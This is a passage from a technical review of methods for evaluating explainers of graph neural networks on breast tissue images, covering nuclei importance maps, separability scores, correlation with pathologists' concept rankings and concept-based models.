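Nuclei importance maps also lack scores for nuclei that the software failed to find, even if the pathologist marked them. Suppose the pathologist in the ten-nucleus example had marked an eleventh nucleus that the software missed. Leaving it out keeps the AUC at 0.83, while placing it at the bottom of the ranking lowers the AUC to 20/30 = 0.67. The higher figure describes the explainer and the lower one describes the whole system that a pathologist would use, so it makes sense to report both. Researchers also need a rule for matching marks to outlines,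 such as requiring the mark to lie inside the outline. If the software has merged two nuclei and the pathologist marked only one of them, no rule is fully satisfactory.

### Choosing k, a baseline and what to report

The number of selected nuclei, $k$, limits the possible score. If a map selects 25 nuclei, the IoU cannot exceed 0.25 when the pathologist marked 100, and the precision cannot exceed 0.20 when the pathologist marked only five. Setting $k$ to the number of marks makes a perfect score possible, but a user of the map would not know that number. Plotting the score over a range of $k$, such as the 5 to 50 nuclei that Jaume and colleagues used, avoids depending on one choice. The random baseline belongs on the same graph because it may also change with $k$.

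Shuffling the scores among the nuclei is the simplest baseline, but it is easy to beat because tumour nuclei and the high scores on most maps are clustered, while shuffled scores are scattered. Shifting or rotating the real map over the tissue is a stricter control because it preserves the clusters. Using an untrained network, as in the study by Graziani and colleagues, also preserves some of the smoothness that comes from the explainer.

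Scoring each RoI separately and then averaging the results is usually better than pooling all the nuclei. Pooling compares nuclei scores from different RoIs, and these scores may not be on the same scale. In BRACS, malignant RoIs would also dominate the pooled result, because they have about four times as many nuclei as atypical RoIs.

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a standard card for reporting such results. The team works at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The card describes the explainer, its intended use, its limitations and its validation. It also reports plausibility, fidelity (faithfulness), usefulness and consistency under small changes to the image. The team suggests measuring plausibility with IoU or rank correlation.

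They tried the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion at an exactly known position. This removes the problem of incomplete marks, but positions in real tissue are not known with such certainty. They also propose more than one level of reference, such as the lesion itself and the surrounding structures that experts look at. A similar approach for breast tissue could score tumour nuclei and myoepithelial cells separately, so that highlighting cells that help to rule out invasion would not lower a map's score.

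The framework sets no pass mark and leaves developers to justify one for each application. A universal threshold would make little sense because the scores depend so much on the cut-off and on how common the marked nuclei are. The proposed order of testing is more debatable. Lago and colleagues assess plausibility before fidelity and use both to decide which explanations go on to human evaluation, although they also stress that the two are independent. A map that correctly reveals a classifier's reliance on the wrong cells could fail on plausibility and so might never reach the people who most need to see it.

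## Scoring explanations by size, shape and other pathologists' terms

Jaume and colleagues wanted to evaluate how well the nuclei selected by each explainer agree with those that matter to a pathologist. Measures of overlap require a pathologist to have marked the nuclei, and none had done so for their study. They instead measured the size, shape, spacing and texture of the nuclei highlighted in each explainer's map, then calculated how strongly these measurements differed between benign, atypical and malignant RoIs.

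The team considers expert evaluation of maps subjective, time-consuming and expensive. Four maps for each of the 626 test RoIs would total 2,504, and every new explainer would add another 626. The team also objects that such evaluation doesn't describe results in the terms pathologists use, such as the size of the important nuclei or how irregular their outlines are. For instance, a map can have an IoU of 0.60 whether it misses the largest nuclei or the smallest.

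The argument about cost is convincing, but the scoring is still subjective because someone has to choose the concepts and decide how to measure them. Comparing properties also can't show whether a map highlights the right nuclei in a particular RoI.

### Measuring the five concepts

To turn a term such as "irregular" into numbers, Jaume and colleagues use attributes, which are measurements taken from the outline and grey values of each nucleus. The supplement by Jaume and colleagues gives the formulas:

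| Concept | Attribute | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Area | $A$ |
| Shape | Perimeter | $P$ |
| | Roughness | $H/P$ |
| | Eccentricity | $a_{\text{minor}}/a_{\text{major}}$ |
| | Circularity | $4\pi A/P^2$ |
| Shape variation | Shape factor | $4\pi A/H^2$ |
| Density | Mean spacing | Mean distance to the nearest neighbours |
| | Spread of spacing | Standard deviation of those distances |
| Chromaticity | Dissimilarity | $\sum_{i,j}\lvert i-j\rvert\,p(i,j)$ |
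| | Contrast | $\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,p(i,j)$ |
| | Homogeneity | $\sum_{i,j}p(i,j)/(1+(i-j)^2)$ |
| | Angular second moment | $\sum_{i,j}p(i,j)^2$ |
| | Entropy | $-\sum_{i,j}p(i,j)\log p(i,j)$ |
| | Variance | $\sum_{i,j}(i-\mu_i)^2\,p(i,j)$ |

$A$ is the number of pixels in the nucleus, $P$ is its perimeter, and $H$ is the perimeter of its convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form around the nucleus. The major axis is the longest line across the nucleus, and the minor axis is the longest line at right angles to it.

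For example, a nucleus with an area of 400 pixels, a perimeter of 80 and a convex hull perimeter of 74 has a roughness of 74/80 = 0.93, a circularity of 0.79 and a shape factor of 0.92. A perfect circle would score 1 on all three. The shape factor is higher than the circularity because it uses the hull, which passes straight over any notches in the outline. The names "roughness" and "eccentricity" are misleading, because roughness falls as a nucleus gets rougher and eccentricity is highest for a circle.

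The chromaticity formulas describe texture using a grey-level co-occurrence matrix (GLCM), a table in which $p(i,j)$ is the share of neighbouring pixel pairs with grey values $i$ and $j$. The average grey value is $\mu_i$. In a uniform nucleus, every pixel has the same grey value, so the contrast and entropy are both 0. In a checkerboard of 0s and 1s, half the pairs are (0, 1) and half are (1, 0), so the contrast is 1 and the entropy is 0.69.

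The paper and its supplement don't quite match. The paper's "density" and "chromaticity" are called "spacing" and "chromatin" in the supplement's table. The paper lists mean density and its standard deviation, but the supplement's formulas use distances, which get smaller as density rises. Dissimilarity appears only in the supplement, so it is unclear whether the published chromaticity scores average five attributes or six.

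Some attributes also fit their concepts poorly. Perimeter counts towards shape, but it also depends on size, since doubling a nucleus's diameter without changing its shape doubles its perimeter. Shape variation means how much nuclei differ from one another, which the shape factor of a single nucleus can't show. The spread of shape factors across nuclei can show this, but pooling nuclei from many RoIs mixes differences within a tumour with differences between tumours.

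The chromaticity attributes have a larger gap because none of the six formulas measures darkness, although pathologists expect benign nuclei to be light and atypical ones to be dark. Adding 10 to every grey value in a nucleus leaves all six results unchanged. The formulas can still detect the uneven texture of vesicular chromatin.

### From a map to a separability score

Class separability is the distance between the distributions of an attribute in the important nuclei of two classes. Jaume and colleagues calculate it as follows:

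1. Scale each attribute across all RoIs, so that areas in pixels and texture values become comparable.
2. Choose a number $k$ and keep the $k$ most important nuclei in every RoI.
3. For each class, collect the attribute values of these nuclei in a histogram and convert it to a probability distribution. All classes use the same bins.
4. For each pair of classes, compute the Wasserstein distance between the two histograms.
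5. Average the distances over all the attributes of a concept.
6. Repeat this for $k$ = 5, 10 and so on up to 50, and take the area under the curve of distance against $k$.

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other, where work is the share of nuclei moved multiplied by how far they move. For histograms with bins of width $w$, it is

$$W = w\sum_b \left|F_x(b)-F_y(b)\right|$$

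where $F_x(b)$ is the share of class $x$ in bin $b$ and all the bins below it.

Suppose nuclei are sorted into small, medium and large, with a bin width of 1. Among the important nuclei of malignant RoIs, 10% are small, 30% medium and 60% large. In benign RoIs, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The running totals are 0.1, 0.4 and 1 for malignant RoIs and 0.6, 0.9 and 1 for benign ones. They differ by 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the distance is 1.0, the same distance as moving half of the nuclei by two bins.

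Now suppose nuclei chosen at random have shares of 30%, 40% and 30% in malignant RoIs and 40%, 40% and 20% in benign ones. The running totals differ by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which gives a distance of 0.2. Random selection still separates the classes because malignant nuclei tend to be larger whether or not a map highlights them. In this example, the explainer's selection puts the two classes five times as far apart as random selection does.

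The Wasserstein distance reflects how far apart the values are. If all benign nuclei are small, the distance is 1 when all malignant nuclei are medium and 2 when they are all large. A measure of histogram overlap would be zero in both cases.

With five concepts and three pairs of classes, each explainer gets 15 separability scores. Jaume and colleagues summarise them for each pair with

$$s_{\max}=\max_c S_c,\qquad s_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_c S_c$$

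where $S_c$ is the score for concept $c$. Maximum separability is therefore the score of the concept that differs most, and average separability is the mean over all five. A third statistic, correlated separability, compares the five scores with pathologists' own ranking of the concepts.

The team then adds up the scores for the three pairs of classes, weighting each by risk. Confusing a malignant lesion with a benign one is more dangerous than confusing it with an atypical one, so the weight is the number of steps between the classes on the scale from benign through atypical to malignant. Benign versus malignant gets 2, and the other two pairs get 1. The weights are symmetric, so calling a cancer benign counts the same as calling benign tissue cancer, although a missed cancer is usually worse for the patient.

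### How the explainers ranked

GNNExplainer had the highest maximum separability for every pair:

| Explainer | Benign–atypical | Benign–malignant | Atypical–malignant | Risk-weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 3.26 | 6.24 | 3.48 | 19.22 |
| GraphGrad-CAM++ | 1.27 | 4.42 | 3.40 | 13.51 |
| GraphGrad-CAM | 1.24 | 4.41 | 3.36 | 13.42 |
| GraphLRP | 2.33 | 2.46 | 1.28 | 8.53 |
| Random baseline | 1.02 | 1.26 | 1.11 | 4.65 |

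GNNExplainer's total is 3.26 + 2 × 6.24 + 3.48 = 19.22, about four times that of the random baseline, which selects $k$ nuclei at random from each RoI. The order was the same for average separability, but the explainers were much closer together:

| Explainer | Benign–atypical | Benign–malignant | Atypical–malignant | Risk-weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 1.54 | 2.78 | 1.93 | 9.03 |
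| GraphGrad-CAM++ | 1.18 | 2.58 | 2.09 | 8.43 |
| GraphGrad-CAM | 1.15 | 2.57 | 2.08 | 8.37 |
| GraphLRP | 1.38 | 1.59 | 1.47 | 6.03 |
| Random baseline | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 4.00 |

GNNExplainer's lead over GraphGrad-CAM++ shrinks from 42% to 7%, and both gradient methods overtake GNNExplainer on atypical versus malignant. On benign versus atypical, GraphLRP comes second and the gradient methods score barely above random. Setting all the risk weights to 1 would not change the order in either table.

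Jaume and colleagues published the scores for each concept only for GNNExplainer:

| Concept | Benign–atypical | Benign–malignant | Atypical–malignant | Risk-weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3.26 | 6.24 | 3.47 | 19.21 |
| Chromaticity | 1.44 | 2.31 | 2.07 | 8.13 |
| Shape | 1.27 | 2.23 | 1.60 | 7.34 |
| Shape variation | 0.69 | 2.30 | 1.99 | 7.28 |
| Density | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 3.14 |

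Size scores highest by a wide margin, and density scores lowest. Shape variation is ranked third in the paper's text, although shape has a slightly higher total. The size score of 3.47 differs from the 3.48 in the first table, probably because of rounding.

This order comes partly from how the scores are calculated. Size has only one attribute, while shape averages four and chromaticity at least five, so weaker attributes can lower the score of a concept that also has a strong one. If one shape attribute had a distance of 2.0 and the other three had 0.4, shape would score only 0.8. As a partial check, the supplement compares the concepts using only the best attribute of each, and size still came first.

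Some of the results fit what pathologists expect. Size differs most between benign and malignant nuclei, as it should. Nuclei should look alike within the benign class and within the atypical class, and shape variation has its lowest score for that pair of classes. Density fits less well, because pathologists expect variable spacing only in malignant tissue, but density separates benign from atypical nuclei more than it separates either from malignant nuclei.

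### How far the ranking depends on size

GNNExplainer's lead in average separability comes entirely from its strongest concept. Without the highest concept score in each average, the averages of the remaining four concepts, summed over the three pairs without risk weights, are 5.0 for both gradient methods, 4.6 for GNNExplainer, 4.0 for GraphLRP and 2.9 for the random baseline. GNNExplainer selects nuclei that differ much more in size, while the gradient methods select nuclei that differ somewhat more in the remaining concepts.

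The ranking therefore depends on how the team scaled nuclear area relative to the other attributes. If size is also the strongest concept for GraphGrad-CAM++, halving all the size distances would leave the two explainers nearly tied, with unweighted totals of 4.95 and 4.94. The evidence that GNNExplainer produces the greatest separation in nuclear size is much stronger than the evidence that it is best overall.

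In two cases, the published tables give a maximum that is smaller than the average of the same five numbers, which is impossible. For atypical versus malignant, GraphLRP has a maximum of 1.28 and an average of 1.47. For benign versus atypical, the random baseline has a maximum of 1.02 and an average of 1.05. A difference in scale between the two tables probably doesn't explain this, because GNNExplainer's maxima and averages both agree with its scores for the individual concepts. The numbers would make sense if the first table gave the score for size throughout instead of the true maximum, but that is only a guess. Jaume and colleagues' conference paper has the same values.

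Correcting these two entries would probably not change the order. GraphLRP's maximum for atypical versus malignant must be at least 1.47, which would raise its risk-weighted total from 8.53 to at least 8.72. It would need a much larger correction to reach GraphGrad-CAM's 13.42.

### Scaling, bins and outlines

Jaume and colleagues don't specify how they scaled the attributes, and the choice can matter a lot. One common method sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. If nuclear areas run from 100 to 900 pixels, a difference of 200 pixels becomes 0.25. If the software also outlines a clump of nuclei as a single object of 4,100 pixels, the same difference becomes 0.05. That one mistake would make size appear far less important. Comparing explainers on size alone would still be fair, because the same scaling applies to all of them, but the comparison between size and other concepts would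 change.

Binning can also hide differences between nuclei. With bins 100 pixels wide, nuclei of 310 and 340 pixels fall into the same bin and are treated as the same size. If the distance calculation leaves out the bin width, splitting every bin in two would roughly double the distance. The team used a fixed bin width but does not report it.

The unit of separability is also unclear. If the distance were 0.1 at every $k$, the area under the curve would be 4.5 with $k$ itself on the horizontal axis, but 0.9 with the ten values of $k$ spaced one unit apart. The random baseline's three averages add up to exactly 3.00, so their mean is 1. The team may have divided the scores by the random average, in which case a score of 2 would be twice the random level. But the paper doesn't mention such a step, and the total could be a coincidence. The released code should show whether the scores were divided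 this way. Until someone has checked it, ratios between explainers are safer to interpret than the values themselves.

All the measurements depend on the outlines that Hover-Net draws. If it merges two neighbouring nuclei, they look like one large nucleus with a notched outline, which is close to what pathologists expect in malignant tissue. If Hover-Net merges nuclei more often in malignant RoIs, this would increase the separation in size and shape without any real difference between the nuclei. Measuring a sample of highlighted nuclei by hand would show the size of this effect.

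### How the number of selected nuclei affects the score

Combining ten values of $k$ avoids depending on one arbitrary choice, but each value still selects a much smaller share of a large RoI than of a small one.

This can create a difference between classes that have identical nuclei. Suppose nuclear area follows the same bell curve in all three classes and a map ranks nuclei by area. The top 25 come from an average of 635 nuclei in an atypical RoI, 1,331 in a benign one and 2,521 in a malignant one. A larger pool contains more extreme nuclei, so the selected nuclei would lie about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean in atypical tissue, 2.4 in benign and 2.7 in malignant. Atypical and malignant nuclei would therefore appear to differ by half a standard deviation.

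The random baseline does not reveal this problem, because randomly chosen nuclei have the same average size however large the pool is. Selecting a fixed percentage of nuclei in each RoI would largely remove the problem, as would drawing the same number of nuclei from every RoI and ranking only those.

The supplement says that separability decreases when $k$ decreases because a smaller $k$ brings in more unimportant nuclei. But $k$ is the number of nuclei selected, so a smaller $k$ brings in fewer of them. The team probably meant "increasing $k$", which would make the reasoning correct. If separability did fall as $k$ became smaller, the five highest-ranked nuclei would be less distinctive than the top 50, which would be a poor result for the explainer.

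### High separability without agreement

The Wasserstein distance has no direction. If a map highlighted mostly large nuclei in benign RoIs and mostly small ones in malignant RoIs, the two histograms in the earlier example would swap places and the distance would still be 1.0. A pathologist would find such a map absurd. Therefore, maximum and average separability alone can't show that highlighted nuclei look the way pathologists expect.

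Jaume and colleagues checked the direction separately using histograms for $k$ = 25. For GNNExplainer and both gradient methods, the important nuclei in malignant RoIs had larger areas and higher texture entropy than those in benign RoIs, as expected. This makes a complete reversal unlikely for these two concepts, but the check does not affect the scores. Reporting the signed difference in each attribute's mean beside the distance would show the direction.

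Average separability also increases when classes differ in ways that pathologists do not expect. Benign and atypical nuclei should both have low shape variation, so GNNExplainer's score of 0.69 for this pair looks reasonable. An explainer that scored 2.0 for the pair would get a higher average even though it fit the pathologists' description less well.

The selected nuclei may also be of different types. Lymphocytes have small nuclei, so a map that highlighted lymphocytes in benign RoIs and tumour nuclei in malignant ones would score highly for size, even though a pathologist would not call the tissue benign because of the lymphocytes. Counting the types of nuclei selected in each class would reveal this. On the example images, GNNExplainer and the gradient methods gave little importance to lymphocytes outside the glands, but the team reports no counts for the whole dataset.

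The two scores are therefore best understood as measures of how distinctive the highlighted nuclei are in terms pathologists understand. They use the map, the measurements and the class labels, and involve no further check on the model.

The evidence also comes from one dataset and one trained network. The team reports no error margins and doesn't mention repeating the random selection or training the network more than once. The two gradient methods differ by only 0.06 in their weighted averages, which is not a good basis for ranking them. GNNExplainer's 7% lead in average separability could also be within the variation between training runs. Repeating the whole procedure with several trained networks, and resampling patients each time, would test this.

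### Does better classification produce better explanations?

Jaume and colleagues found that average separability was higher for pairs of classes that the GNN distinguished more accurately. GNNExplainer's average rose from 1.54 for benign versus atypical (77.2% accuracy) to 1.93 for atypical versus malignant (80.4%) and 2.78 for benign versus malignant (90.3%). The averages for the other three explainers followed the same order, but those for the random baseline did not. The team concluded that better classification leads to better explanations, and even described an explainer's quality as "directly proportional" to classification performance.

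Three pairs are too few to support a link between accuracy and separability. Even if the two were unrelated, the pairs would rank in the same order on both one time in six. The four explainers aren't independent confirmations, because they all explain the same network on the same tissue. The relationship also isn't proportional. From the hardest pair to the easiest, accuracy increases by 17% and GNNExplainer's average separability by 81%.

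A simpler explanation is that benign and malignant nuclei look very different. This would make the two classes easier to tell apart and would also increase the distance between the highlighted nuclei, without one causing the other. This explanation could hold even though the random baseline's averages hardly vary between pairs, because the visible differences may be concentrated in a minority of nuclei that random selection would mostly miss.

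Misclassified RoIs may also contribute. The algorithm groups nuclei by tumour type, which seems to mean the pathologists' label, while each map explains the class that the GNN predicted. If the GNN mistakes a malignant RoI for benign, the nuclei that supported the benign prediction would go into the malignant histogram. Such mistakes would bring the two histograms closer together, even if the explainer worked equally well on every RoI. Repeating the calculation on only the correctly classified RoIs would test this.

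A fairer test of the general claim would keep the pair of classes fixed and vary the network. Researchers could train networks of different accuracy on benign versus malignant RoIs and score the same explainer on each. If separability still rose with accuracy, the difference between the tissues could not explain the rise.

### Later studies

Abdous et al. later compared explainers on BRACS by removing nuclei in order of importance and recording how the predictions changed. They used HACT-Net and all seven subtypes, and found the same order as for average separability, with GNNExplainer first, followed by GraphGrad-CAM++, GraphGrad-CAM and GraphLRP. Because the network is different and the measure does not depend on nuclear size, this result supports the general order, though it gives less support to the small gap between the two gradient methods.

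*Towards the Explanation of Graph Neural Networks in Digital Pathology* (Yu, 2021) introduced an explainer called IFExplainer. Its explanations are meant to be necessary for the prediction and sufficient to reveal the graph's most important substructures. The paper reports superior performance on BRACS, but an independent comparison would be more convincing than a test of its own explainer.

A fixed list of concepts, like the five used by Jaume and colleagues, covers only what its designers thought to include. In *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks*, Farace di Villaforesta, Magister and colleagues (2023) instead extracted concepts from a model trained on breast cancer cell graphs. They scored these concepts by completeness, which is how well the class can be predicted from the concepts alone. Extracted concepts can include patterns missing from the list of five, but they have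 no names, so a pathologist has to work out what each one represents.

Separability has not become a standard way to compare explainers. *Graph Neural Networks in Histopathology* (Brussee, Buzzanca and colleagues, 2024) reviews 156 papers that apply GNNs to tissue images. Its discussion of explainability names several explainers, including some designed for pathology, but offers no measure for choosing between them. Jaume and colleagues suggested extending their method to car parts or human poses by replacing the nuclear concepts with suitable ones. Anyone who does so will also have to choose the attributes, the scaling and the number of selected parts, and should report how the ranking of explainers changes with those choices.

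## Comparing the model's ranking of nuclear features with pathologists' rankings

Maximum and average separability can be high even when the highlighted nuclei differ in a property that pathologists consider unimportant. Jaume and colleagues therefore added correlated separability, which is high when the concepts that differ most between classes are also the ones pathologists rank as most relevant.

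### From pathologists' ranks to a correlation

The team asked three pathologists to rank the five concepts by their relevance to distinguishing each pair of classes. One question was how important nuclear shape is for deciding that an atypical RoI is neither benign nor malignant. This question combines two comparisons, and shape could help with only one of them. The team rescaled the ranks for each pair to run from 0 to 1, and the resulting table is the pathological prior. Because the prior doesn't depend on any map, researchers can reuse it for new explainers.

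For each pair of classes, correlated separability is the Pearson correlation between the five separability scores $S_c$ and the five prior values $P_c$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_c (S_c-\bar S)(P_c-\bar P)}{\sqrt{\sum_c (S_c-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c (P_c-\bar P)^2}}$$

where $\bar S$ and $\bar P$ are the averages over the five concepts. A value of 1 means that separability rises in a straight line with relevance, and −1 means that it falls in a straight line. With the same risk weights as before, the total over the three pairs can range from −4 to 4.

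Jaume and colleagues did not publish the values of the prior, so the following example combines GNNExplainer's real scores for benign versus malignant with an invented prior:

| Concept | Separability | Invented prior | Product of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 6.24 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Shape | 2.23 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Shape variation | 2.30 | 0.75 | −0.12 |
| Density | 0.80 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Chromaticity | 2.31 | 0.5 | 0 |

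The averages are 2.78 and 0.5. The products add up to 2.74 and the denominator is 3.23, so the correlation is 0.85. If the pathologists had instead ranked shape variation first and size second, the correlation would drop to 0.54. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the separability scores, would drop less, from 0.90 to 0.70.

The order of the three middle concepts hardly affects the correlation, because their separability scores are so similar. With size first and density last, every order of the other three gives a correlation of 0.84 or 0.85. The result therefore depends mainly on where the pathologists place size and density.

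Correlation also does not measure how large the differences between concepts are. An explainer with scores of 1.04 for size, 1.01 for shape, 1.03 for shape variation, 1.00 for density and 1.02 for chromaticity would correlate perfectly with the invented prior, although its concepts separate the classes almost equally well. Like the other two statistics, correlated separability does not account for the direction of a difference.

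### The best separation did not bring the best agreement

| Explainer | Benign–atypical | Benign–malignant | Atypical–malignant | Unweighted total | Risk-weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphGrad-CAM++ | −0.01 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.16 | 1.74 |
| GraphGrad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.14 | 1.71 |
| GNNExplainer | −0.02 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| Random baseline | −0.37 | −0.31 | −0.18 | −0.86 | −1.17 |
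| GraphLRP | −0.15 | −0.49 | −0.23 | −0.87 | −1.36 |

GNNExplainer had the highest maximum and average separability but comes third here, behind both gradient methods. One likely reason is that size dominates its scores, while the gradient methods' scores are more even. If pathologists consider several concepts important, more even scores may fit their ranking better.

The published correlations also give some information about the missing prior. Any ranking without ties that puts size first would have a correlation of at least 0.49 with GNNExplainer's benign–malignant scores, but the reported value is 0.36. Either the pathologists ranked another concept above size, or their combined ranks left other concepts level with it or close behind. This is surprising, because Jaume and colleagues use size as their example of a highly relevant concept for this pair. Publishing the 15 values of the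 prior and each pathologist's ranks would show which explanation is right.

### Why benign versus atypical comes out near zero

Jaume and colleagues take the near-zero correlations as a sign that the explanations and the pathologists emphasise different concepts when separating benign from atypical tissue. For GNNExplainer, size is again the most likely source of the disagreement. It scores 3.26 for this pair, more than twice as much as any other concept, while pathologists expect only a modest change in size. If the pathologists' ranking has no ties, a correlation of −0.02 is possible only if they rank size third or lower.

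Chromatin may add to the mismatch. Pathologists could reasonably rank it high for this pair because of the change from light to dark, which the chromaticity attributes don't measure.

The pathologists' ranks may also be less reliable for this pair. The benign class includes both normal tissue and UDH, and a concept that separates atypical tissue from normal tissue may not separate it from UDH, or vice versa. If the three pathologists ranked the five concepts differently, their average ranks could be similar. Because correlation ignores scale, small differences between those averages would affect it as much as large ones.

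### How much five concepts can show

With only five concepts, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the published values is close to that. A rough 95% confidence interval for GraphGrad-CAM++'s correlation of 0.58 runs from −0.62 to 0.97. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes normally distributed data and independent concepts.

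Counting the possible rankings avoids the assumption about the shape of the data. Of the 120 ways to rank five concepts without ties, 36 correlate with GNNExplainer's benign–malignant scores at 0.36 or higher. A random ranking therefore has a 30% chance of agreeing with those scores at least as well as the pathologists' prior does.

The random baseline's correlations are negative for all three class pairs, so the baseline is a better reference point than zero. When nuclei are chosen at random, the concepts that pathologists rank highly tend to separate the classes slightly less than the others do. GraphGrad-CAM++'s correlation is higher than the baseline's by 0.89 for benign versus malignant and by 0.36 for benign versus atypical, where its own correlation is about zero. The team describes the baseline's agreement with pathologists as significantly worse than that of the three leading explainers,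 but reports no significance test.

GraphLRP's last place depends on the risk weights. Without them, it is level with random selection, at −0.87 against −0.86.

The finding that GNNExplainer separates classes best but agrees less with pathologists therefore describes this experiment fairly, but it is weak evidence about the explainers in general. Although the two positive pairs support the same conclusion, they share a network, a dataset and three pathologists. Comparing each pathologist's ranking with the average of the other two would give a human baseline for the explainers' scores.

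Ranking the 14 individual attributes instead of the five concepts would lower the significance threshold to about 0.53. However, several attributes measure nearly the same thing, so they would provide less evidence than 14 independent ones. Pathologists may also have no opinion on whether texture entropy matters more than texture homogeneity.

### Measuring a concept's influence on the network

Separability describes the nuclei that a map highlights, while concept attribution estimates how the network's output would change if a concept became stronger, for example if the nuclei were larger. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) presented a version for measurable concepts, and *Concept attribution* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2020) extended it.

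The researchers chose the concepts themselves, using the Nottingham system, which pathologists use to grade breast cancer. They derived six measurements from its criteria for nuclear size, shape and texture. Three were area, eccentricity and the Euler number, which is the number of objects minus the number of holes in them. The other three described texture: contrast, angular second moment, and texture correlation, which is high when neighbouring pixels have related grey values.

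The method works as follows:

1. Average each measurement over the nuclei in every patch. The team used 300 patches of breast tissue with hand-drawn nuclear outlines.
2. Pass the patches through the trained network and record the values $\Phi$ at one of its layers. This network separated tumour from non-tumour patches with 92% accuracy.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the measurement from $\Phi$. Its coefficients form a vector $v_c$, which points in the direction in which the measurement increases.
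4. For each test patch, calculate the sensitivity $S_c = v_c\cdot\partial f/\partial\Phi$, where $f$ is the predicted probability of tumour.

Suppose the layer has only two values, the vector for nuclear area is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient of the tumour probability is (0.5, −0.1). The sensitivity is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, so shifting the layer's values towards those of larger nuclei raises the predicted probability of tumour.

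Two scores summarise the sensitivities over many patches. The TCAV score is the share of patches with a positive sensitivity. The bidirectional score also uses their size:

$$Br = R^2\times\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

Here $R^2$ measures how well the regression predicts the concept, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities. The team then divides all the scores by the largest absolute value, so that they lie between −1 and 1. The 2020 results for breast tissue were:

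| Concept | TCAV | Br |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Contrast | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Angular second moment | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Texture correlation | 0.01 | −1 |

Higher contrast raised the predicted probability of tumour, while a more uniform or regular texture lowered it. Graziani and colleagues consider the explanations consistent with clinical guidelines. The texture results broadly support this, but the result for nuclear area is ambiguous. The Br score for area is slightly positive, yet larger nuclei raised the tumour probability in only 34% of patches. A minority of patches with strong positive sensitivities could explain both results. Pathologists give higher grades to larger nuclei, so the model agrees with them only weakly on size, if at all.

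In the 2018 study, Graziani and colleagues repeated the calculation 30 times and tested the scores against those expected from a random direction. Both scores differed significantly from chance for area and the three texture measures, but not for eccentricity. This test shows that the scores are stable when the calculation is repeated, but not that they hold for new patients.

The 2020 analysis left out eccentricity and the Euler number because the network had not learned them well enough for the regression to predict them. That makes sense for calculating sensitivities, but it also removes a possible disagreement between the network and pathologists. Nuclear shape matters to pathologists, so a network that doesn't represent it should score lower in a comparison with them. Alternatively, the measurements may be at fault, since eccentricity describes how elongated a nucleus is, and an elongated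 nucleus can have a smooth outline.

No pathologist ranked the concepts or rated the explanations in these studies, and the team left a user evaluation to future work. Anyone who collected such rankings could correlate them with the Br scores, the way Jaume and colleagues used their prior. They object that concepts measured over a whole image don't suit large tissue images, which contain many local features. For example, a few very large nuclei among hundreds of small ones hardly change a patch's average nuclear area.

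### Training a model on pathologists' own terms

Another approach makes the terms part of the model. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) trained a network to label each pixel with a term such as "poorly formed glands". The Gleason system grades prostate cancer by the architecture of its glands, currently using patterns 3 to 5. Each term belongs to one pattern, and the model adds the probabilities of a pattern's terms to get the probability of that pattern. If a pixel has a 40% probability of individual glands (pattern 3), 35% of poorly formed glands and 25% of glomeruloid glands (both pattern 4), the model assigns it to pattern 4 with 60% probability, even though the most likely single term belongs to pattern 3.

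Pathologists had much more influence on the vocabulary than in concept attribution. An experienced urological pathologist shortened a published description of the Gleason patterns and divided it into separate terms. A panel of nine specialists then revised the wording to match current international terminology. Three pathologists marked the terms on each of 1,015 images of small tissue cores.

The pathologists agreed less as the terms became more specific. At least two of the three chose the same label for 98% of tissue pixels with Gleason patterns, 86% with the main terms and 68% with the most detailed terms. The team therefore trained the final model on the main terms, and used soft labels to keep every pathologist's opinion. If two pathologists mark a pixel as poorly formed glands and one marks it as individual glands, the model learns from a 67% to 33% split instead of a single label.

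The model built around pathologists' terms agreed with the majority of pathologists on the Gleason patterns with a Dice score of 0.713, compared with 0.691 for a model trained on the patterns directly. The difference is small, and the error margins come from only three training runs per model. Still, the result suggests that a model can use pathologists' terms without becoming less accurate. The score excludes pixels on which all three pathologists disagreed, but there were few of these at the pattern level.

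Among the terms the model regularly predicted, accuracy ranged from 44% for poorly formed glands to 74% for individual glands. The model never confidently predicted three rare terms (glomeruloid glands, single cells and comedonecrosis). Comedonecrosis, a form of cell death inside tumour glands, is important for assessing a patient's risk. In 55% of the pixels marked as comedonecrosis, at least one pathologist had chosen "solid groups of tumor cells", which may have made the term harder to learn. Mittmann and colleagues point out that the model usually confused such terms with others from the same Gleason pattern, so it could give the right grade with a wrong explanation.

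### Concept models without hand-labelled concepts

Marking terms on a thousand images takes many pathologists. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (Sun, Tessier and colleagues, 2025) avoids this labelling by using CONCH, a model trained on pairs of pathology images and captions. CONCH converts images and phrases into comparable lists of numbers, so the similarity between a patch and a phrase such as "nuclear pleomorphism" can serve as a concept score. The paper's classifier selects 20 patches from a slide and predicts tumour or normal from a weighted sum of their concept scores.

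GPT-4o, a language model, drafted the lists of concepts, and a pathologist refined them. A pathologist also checked patches with high scores for each concept, because CONCH had given patches of fat a high score for "fibrous tissue". The final lists had 13 concepts for CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph node slides, and 14 for PANDA, a collection of prostate biopsies.

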